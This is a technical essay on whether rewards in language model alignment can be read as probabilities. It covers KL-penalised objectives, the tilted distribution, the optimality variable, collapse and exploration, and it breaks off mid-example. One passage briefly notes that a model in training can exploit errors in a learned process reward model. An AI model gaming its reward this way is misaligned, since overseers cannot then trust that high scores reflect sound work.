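# When a Reward Can Be Read as a Probability in Language Model Alignment

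## Rewards, probabilities and the question of how they relate

Developers fit a language model to human wishes largely by scoring its responses and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more common. The score is usually called the reward. Many theorists raise e to the power of the reward and treat the result as the probability that the response is "good" or "optimal". On that reading, training a model is a form of Bayesian inference, which revises an initial distribution in light of evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) write in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that fitting a language model to preferences "is essentially a Bayesian inference problem".

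The idea of reading a reward as a probability came to language models from control theory and robotics. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, defined the probability that an action is optimal as the exponential of its reward, and conceded that this "might at first seem like a peculiar and arbitrary choice". How arbitrary it is depends on what the reward measures, and rewards for language models come from several quite different sources.

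### Language models as distributions

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt x, it assigns every possible response y a probability π(y|x), and these probabilities sum to one. Nobody could store such a list, so the model builds each probability token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard factorisation, in which each token's probability depends on everything before it:

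π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.36. Long responses have tiny probabilities even when every token is an obvious choice. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about two in a hundred trillion. So π(y|x) measures how typical a response is of the model, not how good it is. The probability that the response is good, if there is such a thing, is a separate number.

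### Where rewards come from

A reward r(x,y) is a numerical score for response y to prompt x. When the aim is to please people, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human comparisons. Annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and engineers adjust the network until the preferred response tends to score higher. In the common design that Lambert describes, the network is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole response. Because that number covers everything the annotators cared about, it has to balance qualities that can conflict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, for example, that a response can be safe but unhelpful.

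When answers can be checked, a verifier can replace the reward model. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 if an output solves the query and 0 otherwise, and the success probability as the chance that one sampled output receives a 1. If the reward is the value the verifier returns, the expected reward equals the success probability. For example, if a model's outputs for a query pass 73% of the time, its expected reward on that query is 0.73. Each output still scores 0 or 1, so 0.73 describes the model's sampling on that query rather than the reward of any one output.

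Verifiers of this kind give an outcome reward, which scores a response by its final result. A process reward scores the steps inside the response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the outcome reward as a 0-or-1 indicator of a correct final answer and the process reward as a sum of step scores, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Step scores usually come from a learned network. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe a common type that limits its output to between 0 and 1, so each step's score at least looks like a probability. Depending on the design, it would be a probability of correctness, plausibility or progress, which the survey lists as targets. Lambert warns that a step can be labeled correct even when the solution is not on the right path.

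*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) was an early direct comparison of process supervision, which judges each step of a solution, and outcome supervision, which checks only the final answer. Reward models trained on the same mathematics data with different supervision each picked the best of 500 candidate solutions. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data. One problem with checking final answers was false positives, solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, so a checker accepting a solution was not the same event as the solution being sound. Later training recipes still relied heavily on outcomes. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made verifier-based training popular, was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on verifiable problems. *VeriGate* (2026) cautions that process reward models are learned, so they can be biased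 or miscalibrated, and a model in training can exploit their errors.

### The standard objective

Training on reward alone has a known defect. If one response scores highest, the best strategy is to produce it every time, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this would hold even for a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the language model as it stood before the training step. For each prompt, the objective is

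J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses sampled from the model in training and β is a positive weight, also called the temperature. A large β keeps the model close to where it started.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. In words, it is the average, over responses drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of how much likelier the trained model makes each response than the reference model did. In symbols,

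KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model chooses responses A and B equally often, and the trained model chooses A nine times in ten. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a true distance. If A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the trained model raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. The penalty cancels almost all of that gain when β = 1, and when β = 2 the trained model scores lower on the objective than the reference model it came from.

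The formula also shows why a reward can look like a log-probability, although it need not be the log-probability of any event. The objective is an average of r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], so reward trades against log-probability at the rate β, and a reward divided by β has the units of a log-probability. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, and the result is called the tilted distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites recent work that drops the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning, which sets β to zero and leaves no r/β to interpret.

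### Log-probability and log-odds

Work on this subject uses two logarithmic scales for probability, and many errors come from confusing them. The log-probability of an event with probability p is log p. The log-odds, or logit, is log(p/(1−p)), which compares the chance that the event happens with the chance that it does not.

| p | log-probability, log p | log-odds, log(p/(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
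| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

A log-probability is never above zero, while log-odds can take any value. The two are nearly equal for rare events but diverge for likely ones. Raising a probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the log-probability and 2.4 to the log-odds. Using log-odds as the reward therefore gives an optimiser a strong incentive to make very good responses marginally better, while using log-probabilities gives it almost none.

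### What a score of 2.3 could mean

Suppose, as an invented example, that a response scores 2.3.

A reward of 2.3 might be a utility, a measure of how much good the response does, on a scale whose zero and unit are conventions. In that case, it gives no information about the probability of anything.

A reward might be log-odds, in which case a reward of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.91. This reading is right for a reward model trained as a classifier on single responses that people have labeled good or bad. The classifier's raw output estimates the log-odds of "good", as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

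A reward of 2.3 cannot be a log-probability as it stands, because exp(2.3) is about 10 and a probability cannot exceed one. The same problem arises for every positive reward in Levine's definition. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) calls the problem "harmless for the inference itself", which is right because a common factor cancels when the probabilities over responses are rescaled. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) repairs the definition by subtracting a constant from the reward, large enough to keep every probability at or below one. But the probability that a response is "optimal" then depends on the constant. For a reward of 2.3, it is 0.50 if the constant is 3 and 0.07 if the constant is 5. Only the ratio between two responses' probabilities stays the same, so a response with a reward of 2.3 is always about twice as likely to be "optimal" as one with a reward of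 1.6. If the same two rewards are log-odds instead, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.83, and the first is only 9 per cent higher than the second.

A score can rank responses correctly and carry no further meaning, since any transformation that preserves order leaves the ranking intact. Textbooks differ on what reward models trained on comparisons output. Lambert writes that they output a probability of an input being "of high quality", meaning that it is the chosen answer of a pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that a single score from such a model "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning" until someone adds a calibration step. The second description is correct for a single score, because the usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Scores of 2.3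 and 0 therefore give the same probability, 0.91, as scores of 102.3 and 100.

### What one may do with the number

The choice between these readings determines which arithmetic is valid. Suppose a model scores 2.3 on half its responses and 0 on the other half, and we want a single score for its overall performance. If the scores are utilities, the answer is their mean, 1.15. If they are log-odds, the corresponding probabilities, 0.91 and 0.50, average to 0.70, which converts back to a score of 0.87. If they are log-probabilities up to an additive constant, averaging their exponentials and taking the log gives 1.70. This last result is the closest to 2.3 because exponentials magnify high scores.

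Addition is just as sensitive to whether the quantities are log-probabilities or log-odds. Suppose the first of two reasoning steps is correct with probability 0.9, and the second is correct with probability 0.9 given that the first is. Adding their log-probabilities gives −0.21, the logarithm of 0.81, which is the probability that both steps are correct. Adding their log-odds gives 4.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.988. This can't be the probability that both steps are correct, because it is higher than the probability that the first one is. Adding log-odds is appropriate for combining independent evidence about a single event. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) describes the log-odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the logarithms of the likelihood ratios add. If the event starts at even odds and two independent signs each favour it nine to one, its probability becomes 0.988.

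Wang and colleagues show how adding log-odds can mislead when developers combine a reward for helpfulness with one for harmlessness. In their example, one response has a 0.9 chance of beating a reference response on each quality, while a second has a 0.45 chance on one quality and 0.99 on the other. The summed log-odds are equal, so training on the sum favours neither response. But if the two judgements are independent, the first response has a 0.81 chance of beating the reference on both qualities and the second has a 0.45 chance. Adding log-probabilities would have favoured the first. Utilities can be added only if the value of helpfulness does not depend on how harmless the response is, which is a claim about values that calibration cannot establish.

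A response with a reward of 2.3 on a cooking question is better than one with 1.9 on a tax question if both rewards are utilities on a common scale, or calibrated log-odds of the same kind of event. Training on comparisons guarantees neither, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Adding any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the rewards leaves every training comparison unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that such a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

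In practice the scores can carry more information across prompts than this argument guarantees. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 per cent that a reward model scored highest. They then subtracted from each score the average that the reward model gave to separately generated responses to the same prompt. This does not change any ranking within a prompt, but it replaced 23 to 50 per cent of the selected responses and lowered the selection's average rating for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The loss was considerable, since the raw scores had selected responses averaging 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. The two largest drops were for reward models trained on pairwise preferences, for which c(x) is supposedly free.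 These models had evidently learned something about which prompts tend to receive good answers. Their training objective did not require this, since adding 5 to every score on tax questions would leave the pairwise loss unchanged.

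## The optimality variable and the exact equivalence

Levine's definition treats exp(reward) as the probability that an action is optimal. This lets us replace the question "Which action should the agent take?" with "Given that every step was optimal, which action did the agent probably take?" Bayes' rule answers the second question, and for language models the answer is exactly the solution of the standard penalised objective. This equivalence is a theorem that holds whether or not the exponentiated rewards are probabilities of anything.

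### Conditioning on optimality

Levine starts from an ordinary decision process. At each step t, an agent in state s_t takes an action a_t and moves to a new state, until the process ends after step T. Levine then adds a yes-or-no variable O_t to every step, the optimality variable, with

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)).

A step with a reward of 0 is certain to be optimal, and a step with a reward of −1 is optimal with probability 0.37. Nobody observes O_t. The method is to suppose that O_t = 1 at every step and work out which trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, are then likely. By Bayes' rule, each trajectory's prior probability gets multiplied by one factor of exp(r) per step, so

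p(trajectory | every O_t = 1) ∝ p(trajectory) · exp(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

The exponential looks less arbitrary once we notice that rewards add up along a trajectory, while the probabilities of separate successes multiply. Exponentials are the only continuous functions that turn sums into products, and the temperature sets their scale.

To get a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action, Levine works backwards from the last step. Let m_t(s,a) be the probability that all steps from t onwards are optimal if the agent takes action a in state s. Let m_t(s) be the same probability before the agent has chosen an action. Levine calls these quantities backward messages. At the last step, m_T(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)). At earlier steps, if each action leads to one definite next state s′,

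m_t(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) · m_{t+1}(s′)

m_t(s) = Σ_a p(a|s) · m_t(s,a).

Here p(a|s) is the prior probability of the action, before any conditioning on optimality. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

p(a | s, O_t = … = O_T = 1) = p(a|s) · m_t(s,a) / m_t(s).

An action becomes more probable if it raises the chance of success from this point on, and less probable if it lowers that chance.

Taking logarithms turns the messages into values. With Q(s,a) = log m_t(s,a) and V(s) = log m_t(s),

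Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a p(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)).

The equation for Q is the familiar one from reinforcement learning, in which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. V is the logarithm of an average of exponentials over actions, whereas a standard optimal value uses only the best available action. When one action is much better than the rest, it dominates the average, so Levine calls the operation a soft maximum and V a soft value. These equations assume that the current state and action fully determine the next state. If chance also plays a part, conditioning on success makes good luck more likely, and the values are too optimistic.

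Levine's tutorial unified an older literature. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the exponential solution to independent work on control by Todorov and Kappen and to Ziebart's work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Levine also credits Toussaint's work on stochastic optimal control.

### Tokens as actions

In text generation, the current state and action determine the next state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prefix, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the prefix. Every token earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns the score of the whole response.

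Levine's model becomes the standard setting for language models if we divide rewards by β and use the reference model as the prior over actions. Levine assumes a uniform prior for simplicity and notes that any other prior can be moved into the reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding β · log π_ref(token | prefix) to each token's reward. Keeping the reference model as the prior gives the same policy and makes the algebra easier to follow.

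Since all the reward comes at the end, the message for a prefix is just the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations of it. The soft value, in units of reward, is

V(prefix) = β · log E_ref[exp(r/β) | prefix].

For a finished response, V is the reward itself. For the bare prompt x, the average is the normalising constant Z(x), so V(x) = β · log Z(x). The policy for each token becomes

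π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · exp([V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)] / β).

Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Each intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel. Only the reward at the end and V(x) at the start remain:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

This is the tilted distribution. Adjusting the model token by token with soft values therefore has the same effect as reweighting complete responses.

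In an invented example with β = 1, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. B and C open with the same token, and A opens with a different one. After the shared token, the reference model continues to B with probability 0.75 and to C with probability 0.25, so the message is 0.75 · exp(0.5) + 0.25 · exp(1), or 1.916. After A's token, the message is exp(0), or 1. Averaging the two with weights 0.4 and 0.6 gives Z = 1.366. The tilted model therefore opens with the shared token with probability 0.4 · 1.916/1.366 = 0.561, and then continues to C with probability 0.25 · 2.718/1.916 = 0.355. Overall, C's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.199. The messages 1.916 and 1.366 are greater than 1 and so cannot be probabilities, but the calculation still works.

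### The same answer from the objective

The standard objective, E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), contains no optimality variable. To see that it has the same solution, rearrange the formula for the tilted distribution so that the reward stands alone:

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = E_π[r − β · log(π/π_ref)]

= E_π[β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z(x) − β · log(π/π_ref)]

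= β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

β · log Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So the tilted distribution π* is the unique best policy, and its score is β · log Z(x).

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues gave this proof for language models in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). They noted that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the solution in an earlier paper without deriving it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the argument for the full trajectories of an agent.

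The only condition is that Z(x) be finite. Dymetman notes that this always holds when the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper bound. It can fail otherwise. Suppose the reference model has one response of each length n, which it produces with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the reward is one point per token. With β = 1, a policy that always writes n tokens gets a reward of n and a penalty of only 0.69n. The difference grows with n, so no policy is optimal. Any limit on length makes Z(x) finite.

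Since the maximum of J is β · log Z(x), and Z(x) is an average over the reference model, the proof also establishes an identity for soft values:

β · log E_ref[exp(r/β)] = max over π of {E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)}.

The left side is an unusual kind of average of the rewards the reference model already earns. The right side shows that this average equals the best score a controller can attain, net of its penalty for departing from the reference model. The soft value is at least the plain average reward, because the controller could match the reference model and incur no penalty. It is at most the highest reward, because the penalty is never negative. The same identity holds at every prefix, with π choosing among continuations. A prefix can therefore have a high soft value even when the reference model usually continues it in ways that earn low rewards.

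### Three responses at two temperatures

The example with A, B and C shows how much depends on β.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.439 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.980 |

At β = 1, A remains the most likely response even though it is the worst. C's reward is one point higher than A's, which multiplies C's odds against A by 2.7, but the reference model makes A six times as likely as C. At β = 0.1, the same one-point difference multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

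We can check the identity on these numbers. At β = 1, the tilted model has an average reward of 0.380 and a penalty of 0.068, so its score is 0.312, the logarithm of 1.366. The reference model scores 0.25, with no penalty. A model that always gives C has a reward of 1 but a penalty of 2.30, so it scores −1.30. At β = 0.1, the tilted model is still optimal, but its score of 0.772 is barely higher than the 0.770 for always giving C.

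### Why the result looks like inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues give each part of the formula a Bayesian role. The reference model is the prior. The evidence is O = 1, the supposition that the response is optimal, and its likelihood is p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)). The posterior is then

p(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / p(O = 1),

which is the tilted distribution at β = 1. The normalising constant has become p(O = 1), the probability that a random response from the reference model is optimal.

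Computing this posterior directly is hopeless for a real model, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Variational inference is a standard way around such sums. One chooses a manageable family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Here the family consists of the distributions that a network can produce as its weights vary. Korbak and colleagues derive the search criterion by introducing the trained model π into the formula for the evidence:

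log p(O = 1) = log Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y))

= log E_π[exp(r(y)) · π_ref(y)/π(y)]

≥ E_π[r(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The last step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Statisticians call the final expression an evidence lower bound, and it is the standard objective with β = 1. The proof above shows that it is lower than log p(O = 1) by exactly KL(π ‖ π*), so each training step that raises the objective also brings the model closer to the posterior. The prior enters the objective through the penalty.

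The equivalence holds even when the network cannot represent the posterior. Dymetman states the general version in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, which is that within any set of policies, the one with the highest J also has the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). That policy may still match the target π* poorly. This divergence is averaged over the trained model's own responses, so the model is penalised heavily for producing text that the target makes very unlikely and much less for leaving out text that the target favours.

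### The argument from collapse

Korbak and colleagues prefer the Bayesian view for a practical reason. Training a model on reward alone pushes it towards its single best-scoring response, which they call distribution collapse. They attribute this to the objective itself, since any probability on a lower-scoring response lowers the expected reward. Better exploration would not prevent it, because a learner that had seen every possible response would still converge on the top-scoring one. They also cite studies in which maximising reward made text less fluent or less varied, in tasks including translation, summarisation and code generation.

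Korbak and colleagues consider in a footnote the objection that a user who wants a translation wants the best one. They answer that a model that retains a full distribution lets people measure its uncertainty, and that the single most likely output of a language model is often poor. The first answer is good. The second is weaker, because the most likely output need not be the one with the highest reward, so evidence against choosing the former is not evidence against choosing the latter.

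The collapse argument also depends on there being a single best response. Dymetman points out that a verifier usually accepts many answers, all with a reward of 1. A model that repeats one correct answer then has the same expected reward as a model that spreads its probability over all of them, so collapse is only one of many optima. Adding the penalty removes the tie, because the tilted distribution is the unique optimum.

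Korbak and colleagues conclude that penalised training succeeds because it minimises a divergence. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without divergence minimisation, while some methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. One of these, Generative Distributional Control, minimises the divergence in the opposite direction and obtains comparable results. This is decent evidence for aiming at a target distribution instead of maximising reward. It doesn't show whether exp(r) is a probability, because the divergence to the tilted distribution is the same in both cases.

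Later work has made it less clear how much diversity the penalty protects. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that output diversity kept falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserved some of it but lowered training accuracy. The penalty can also hold back a weak model by keeping valid steps rare if they were rare to begin with. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from the form of the solution that a penalised model cannot collapse, since every response with positive reference probability keeps a positive probability. That is true, but it offers little protection in practice because the probability can be tiny. In the example above, A keeps a probability of 0.0003 at β = 0.1.

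*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected reward and argues that the penalty only opposes it, so developers must tune β carefully. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, also examine the target distribution. At a low setting such as β = 0.001, small differences in reward become enormous ratios of probability, and the tilted distribution puts nearly all its probability on one response. A model that collapses has then matched its target correctly. They also note that responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference model, so no choice of β makes a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one.

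Their remedy is to raise the reward of good but rare responses until the tilted distribution gives each as much probability as a good common response. In their tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, this increased diversity without lowering quality. But the modified reward depends on π_ref, and the likelihood in Bayes' rule should not depend on the prior, so exp(r/β) is a tool for shaping the distribution here rather than a Bayesian likelihood.

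Collapse can also occur when the target is diverse, as Dymetman shows with a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a verifier accepts the nine sequences, out of 27, in which the first and last tokens match. Dymetman restricted the trained model so that its third token could depend only on the second, which meant it could not represent the tilted distribution. At β = 0.2, training put 97 per cent of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on just one of those three, whereas the tilted distribution would have given about half its probability to the other six valid sequences. Even without the restriction, gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed when β was small, so training may not find the best distribution that the theorem identifies.

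### What is proved and what is assumed

The theorem requires a reward, a reference model, a positive β and a finite Z(x). Given these, the tilted distribution maximises the objective, whether the reward is a utility, a log-odds or an arbitrary number. The only property of probability the proof uses is that a policy's probabilities sum to one.

To read the reward as a probability, we must also assume that p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r/β). This assumption has two requirements. The first is that exp(r/β) never exceeds 1. We can ensure this for any bounded reward by subtracting its maximum, which does not change the tilted distribution.

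The second requirement is that some event has this probability, and shifting the reward does not supply one. Subtract 1 from each reward in the example, so that A, B and C score −1, −0.5 and 0. At β = 1, their probabilities of being "optimal" are 0.37, 0.61 and 1. At β = 0.1, they are 0.00005, 0.007 and 1. C is certain to be optimal in both cases because it has the highest reward of the three, and it would be just as certain if all three responses were terrible. A becomes thousands of times less likely to be optimal when a developer lowers β, a training setting, from 1 to 0.1. Neither the response nor its reward has changed, so a probability about the response itself would have stayed the same.

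Levine's treatment suggests that the optimality variable O_t is unnecessary. The model can omit it and instead attach a weight of exp(r) directly to each state and action, as Ziebart did. The inference is identical, rewards can be positive, and Levine describes the choice between the two versions as one of notational convenience. If the derivation works equally well without O_t, its success cannot be evidence that O_t stands for something.

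Korbak and colleagues give an example that meets both requirements. Let r(y) be the logarithm of the probability that a text y is non-offensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, the tilted distribution at β = 1 is the reference model conditioned on being non-offensive, and Z is the chance that a random sample from the reference model is non-offensive. They set β = 1 and remark that the reward can absorb any other value. The algebra allows this, but r/β is then no longer the logarithm of the original probability. The reward in this example is derived from a specified event, whereas most rewards start as numbers, and "optimal" is then a name for whatever event would have the required probability.

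## What event the optimality variable could stand for

Korbak and colleagues described one reward for which the Bayesian reading is literally true, the log-probability that a text is non-offensive. But their general claim, that aligning a model to a reward is Bayesian inference, also has to hold for rewards that were not defined as log-probabilities. Their derivation assumes that the reference model is a prior over responses, that O = 1 is evidence about the response, and that exp(r/β) is the likelihood of that evidence. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, makes the same claim for rewards from both human preferences and verifiers, and treats the source of the reward as the only difference between the two.

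The reference model is a prior over which response it wrote, since π_ref(y|x) is the probability that it writes y given the prompt x. This probability is not a degree of belief that y is true, or that y is better than the alternatives.

The evidence is harder to identify. A doctor who revises a diagnosis after a blood test has observed a positive result. In fine-tuning, the developer observes no comparable event, and instead supposes that O = 1 and works out what would follow. Conditioning on a supposition is legitimate, but we have to know what event O = 1 stands for.

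Whether exp(r/β) is a likelihood also depends on what event, if any, the optimality variable stands for. Fan rightly calls it a "pseudo-likelihood", and describes reward shaping as "likelihood design" and β as a control on how concentrated the posterior is. A doctor can't design a likelihood this way, because the chance that a sick patient tests positive is a fact about the test. Adjusting it to get a more decisive diagnosis would falsify it. So exp(r/β) is a likelihood only if it matches the actual probability of some event.

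### A label with no further meaning

The simplest answer is that O is only a label. Levine reads O_t = 1 as "time step t is optimal", but the derivation works equally well without that reading. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) accept treating O as a label as a valid way to understand some algorithms, with the probabilities serving as "dummy variables".

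The drawback is that the probabilities can no longer be wrong. If a forecaster gives a 37 per cent chance of rain on many days, we can check the forecasts by counting how often it rained on those days. But if a response has a reward of −1 and β = 1, then O = 1 has probability 0.37 by definition, and no observation could show that the right figure was 0.5.

The label could record whether a developer keeps a response during rejection sampling. The developer shifts the rewards so that the highest is zero, draws a response from the reference model, and keeps it with probability exp(r/β), where r is the shifted reward. The kept responses follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the earlier example, with shifted rewards of −1, −0.5 and 0 and β = 1, the developer keeps A 37 per cent of the time, B 61 per cent and C always. About half of all draws are kept, and 44 per cent of the kept responses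 are A, as the tilted distribution requires.

The coin landing heads is a real event with the right frequency, but the developer set the coin's bias from the reward, so the result adds no information about the response beyond the reward. For exp(r/β) to describe the response, O has to be an event that occurs or not for reasons other than the reward.

### "This is the best action"

O = 1 could mean "this response is the best one available", as the word "optimal" suggests, only if the agent is unsure of the rewards. If the rewards are known, C has the highest reward, so C is best with probability 1 and A is best with probability 0, whereas the formula gives A 0.37. If the agent is unsure of the rewards, the probability that a response is best is a well-defined belief, and we can compare it with what the exponentiated rewards produce.

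O'Donoghue and colleagues make the comparison with a small decision problem, Problem 1. An agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent does not know which. Every other action gives 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. If the agent thinks +2 and −2 are equally likely, actions 1 and 2 each have probability 0.5 of being best. The other actions have probability 0, because action 1 always gives a higher reward.

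O'Donoghue and colleagues criticise methods that estimate each action's expected reward, exponentiate it and choose each action with probability proportional to the result. The table gives these probabilities for an example with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.001.

| Action | Expected reward | Probability of being best | Probability of choice, β = 1 | Probability of choice, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
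| Action 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.00000005 |
| The other 998 together | 0.999 each | 0 | 0.9986 | 0.999 |

The agent spends nearly all its time on actions that its information rules out as the best. It tries action 2 about once in 2,700 rounds at β = 1 and once in 22 million at β = 0.1. One cause is that taking the expected reward before the exponential turns "+2 or −2" into 0, which discards the possibility that action 2 gives a higher reward than any other action. The other is that the exponential gives nearly equal weight to actions with nearly equal rewards, even when one is certain to be better than the other.

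O'Donoghue and colleagues measure the loss as regret, which is how much less total reward an agent gets than one that knew the rewards from the start. If there are more than six rounds, the best strategy is to try action 2 immediately. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps choosing action 2 and its regret is zero. If the reward is −2, its regret is 3 and it switches to action 1 for good. The expected regret is 1.5.

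Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, comes close to that. In each round the agent samples one possible world from its current beliefs and takes the action that is best in that world, so it chooses each action with the probability that the action is best. In Problem 1 it tries action 2 with probability 0.5. If it chooses action 1 instead, it learns nothing and samples again. If action 2 gives a reward of 2, the agent takes action 1 once on average before trying action 2, for a regret of 1. If action 2 gives −2, trying it once adds a regret of 3. The expected regret is therefore 2, however many other actions there are. With exponentiated rewards, regret grows in proportion to N even at the best temperature, which is infinite and means choosing at random.

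O'Donoghue and colleagues favour a repair called K-learning, an algorithm that exponentiates the possible rewards before averaging over the agent's beliefs, rather than after. At β = 0.1, action 2's weight becomes the average of exp(20) and exp(−20), and its probability in the illustration rises from one in 22 million to 0.92. This still differs from the probability that action 2 is best, which is 0.5. But they prove a bound on the divergence between K-learning's action probabilities and the probabilities that each action is best, which guarantees that the agent eventually tries any action that might be best. K-learning's expected regret on Problem 1 is at most 2.2.

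This may apply only partly to language models. O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that methods based on exponentiated rewards can perform extremely well when exploration is not the bottleneck. A developer with a fixed reward model can also score any response on request, so the reward being optimised contains no hidden +2 or −2. These are good reasons to train towards the tilted distribution, but they do not support reading O as "best", because that reading fails whenever the rewards are known.

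Reading O = 1 as "this response is best" also confuses the hypothesis with the evidence. In Thompson sampling, "this action is best" is the hypothesis and the rewards seen so far are the evidence, whereas in the argument about language models, O = 1 is the evidence and the response is the hypothesis. Computing the probability that a response is best requires a prior over rewards, but a reference model is a prior over responses.

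### Computing a real probability of being best

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, set out to compute the probability that an action is optimal, which the optimality variable had seemed to represent. They list Levine's formula as a poor approximation to this probability because it does not account for what the agent does not know. To replace it, they first had to define optimality for an action taken partway through a sequence, which is delicate.

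Their example is a chain of L states. At each state before the last, the agent can move right for a tiny negative reward or leave for a reward of zero. The reward at the last state is fixed at either +1 or −1, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The optimal plan is either to leave at once or to go right all the way.

Exponentiated rewards make moving right and leaving about equally likely at every state. With 20 states, the agent needs 19 moves right in a row to reach the end, which takes about half a million attempts on average. Choosing each action with its true probability of being best at that state does no better. At every state, moving right is best if the chain ends in +1 and leaving is best if it ends in −1, so each probability is again 0.5. Because the agent makes a separate random choice at each state, it can walk partway along the chain and then leave, which is not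 optimal for either ending.

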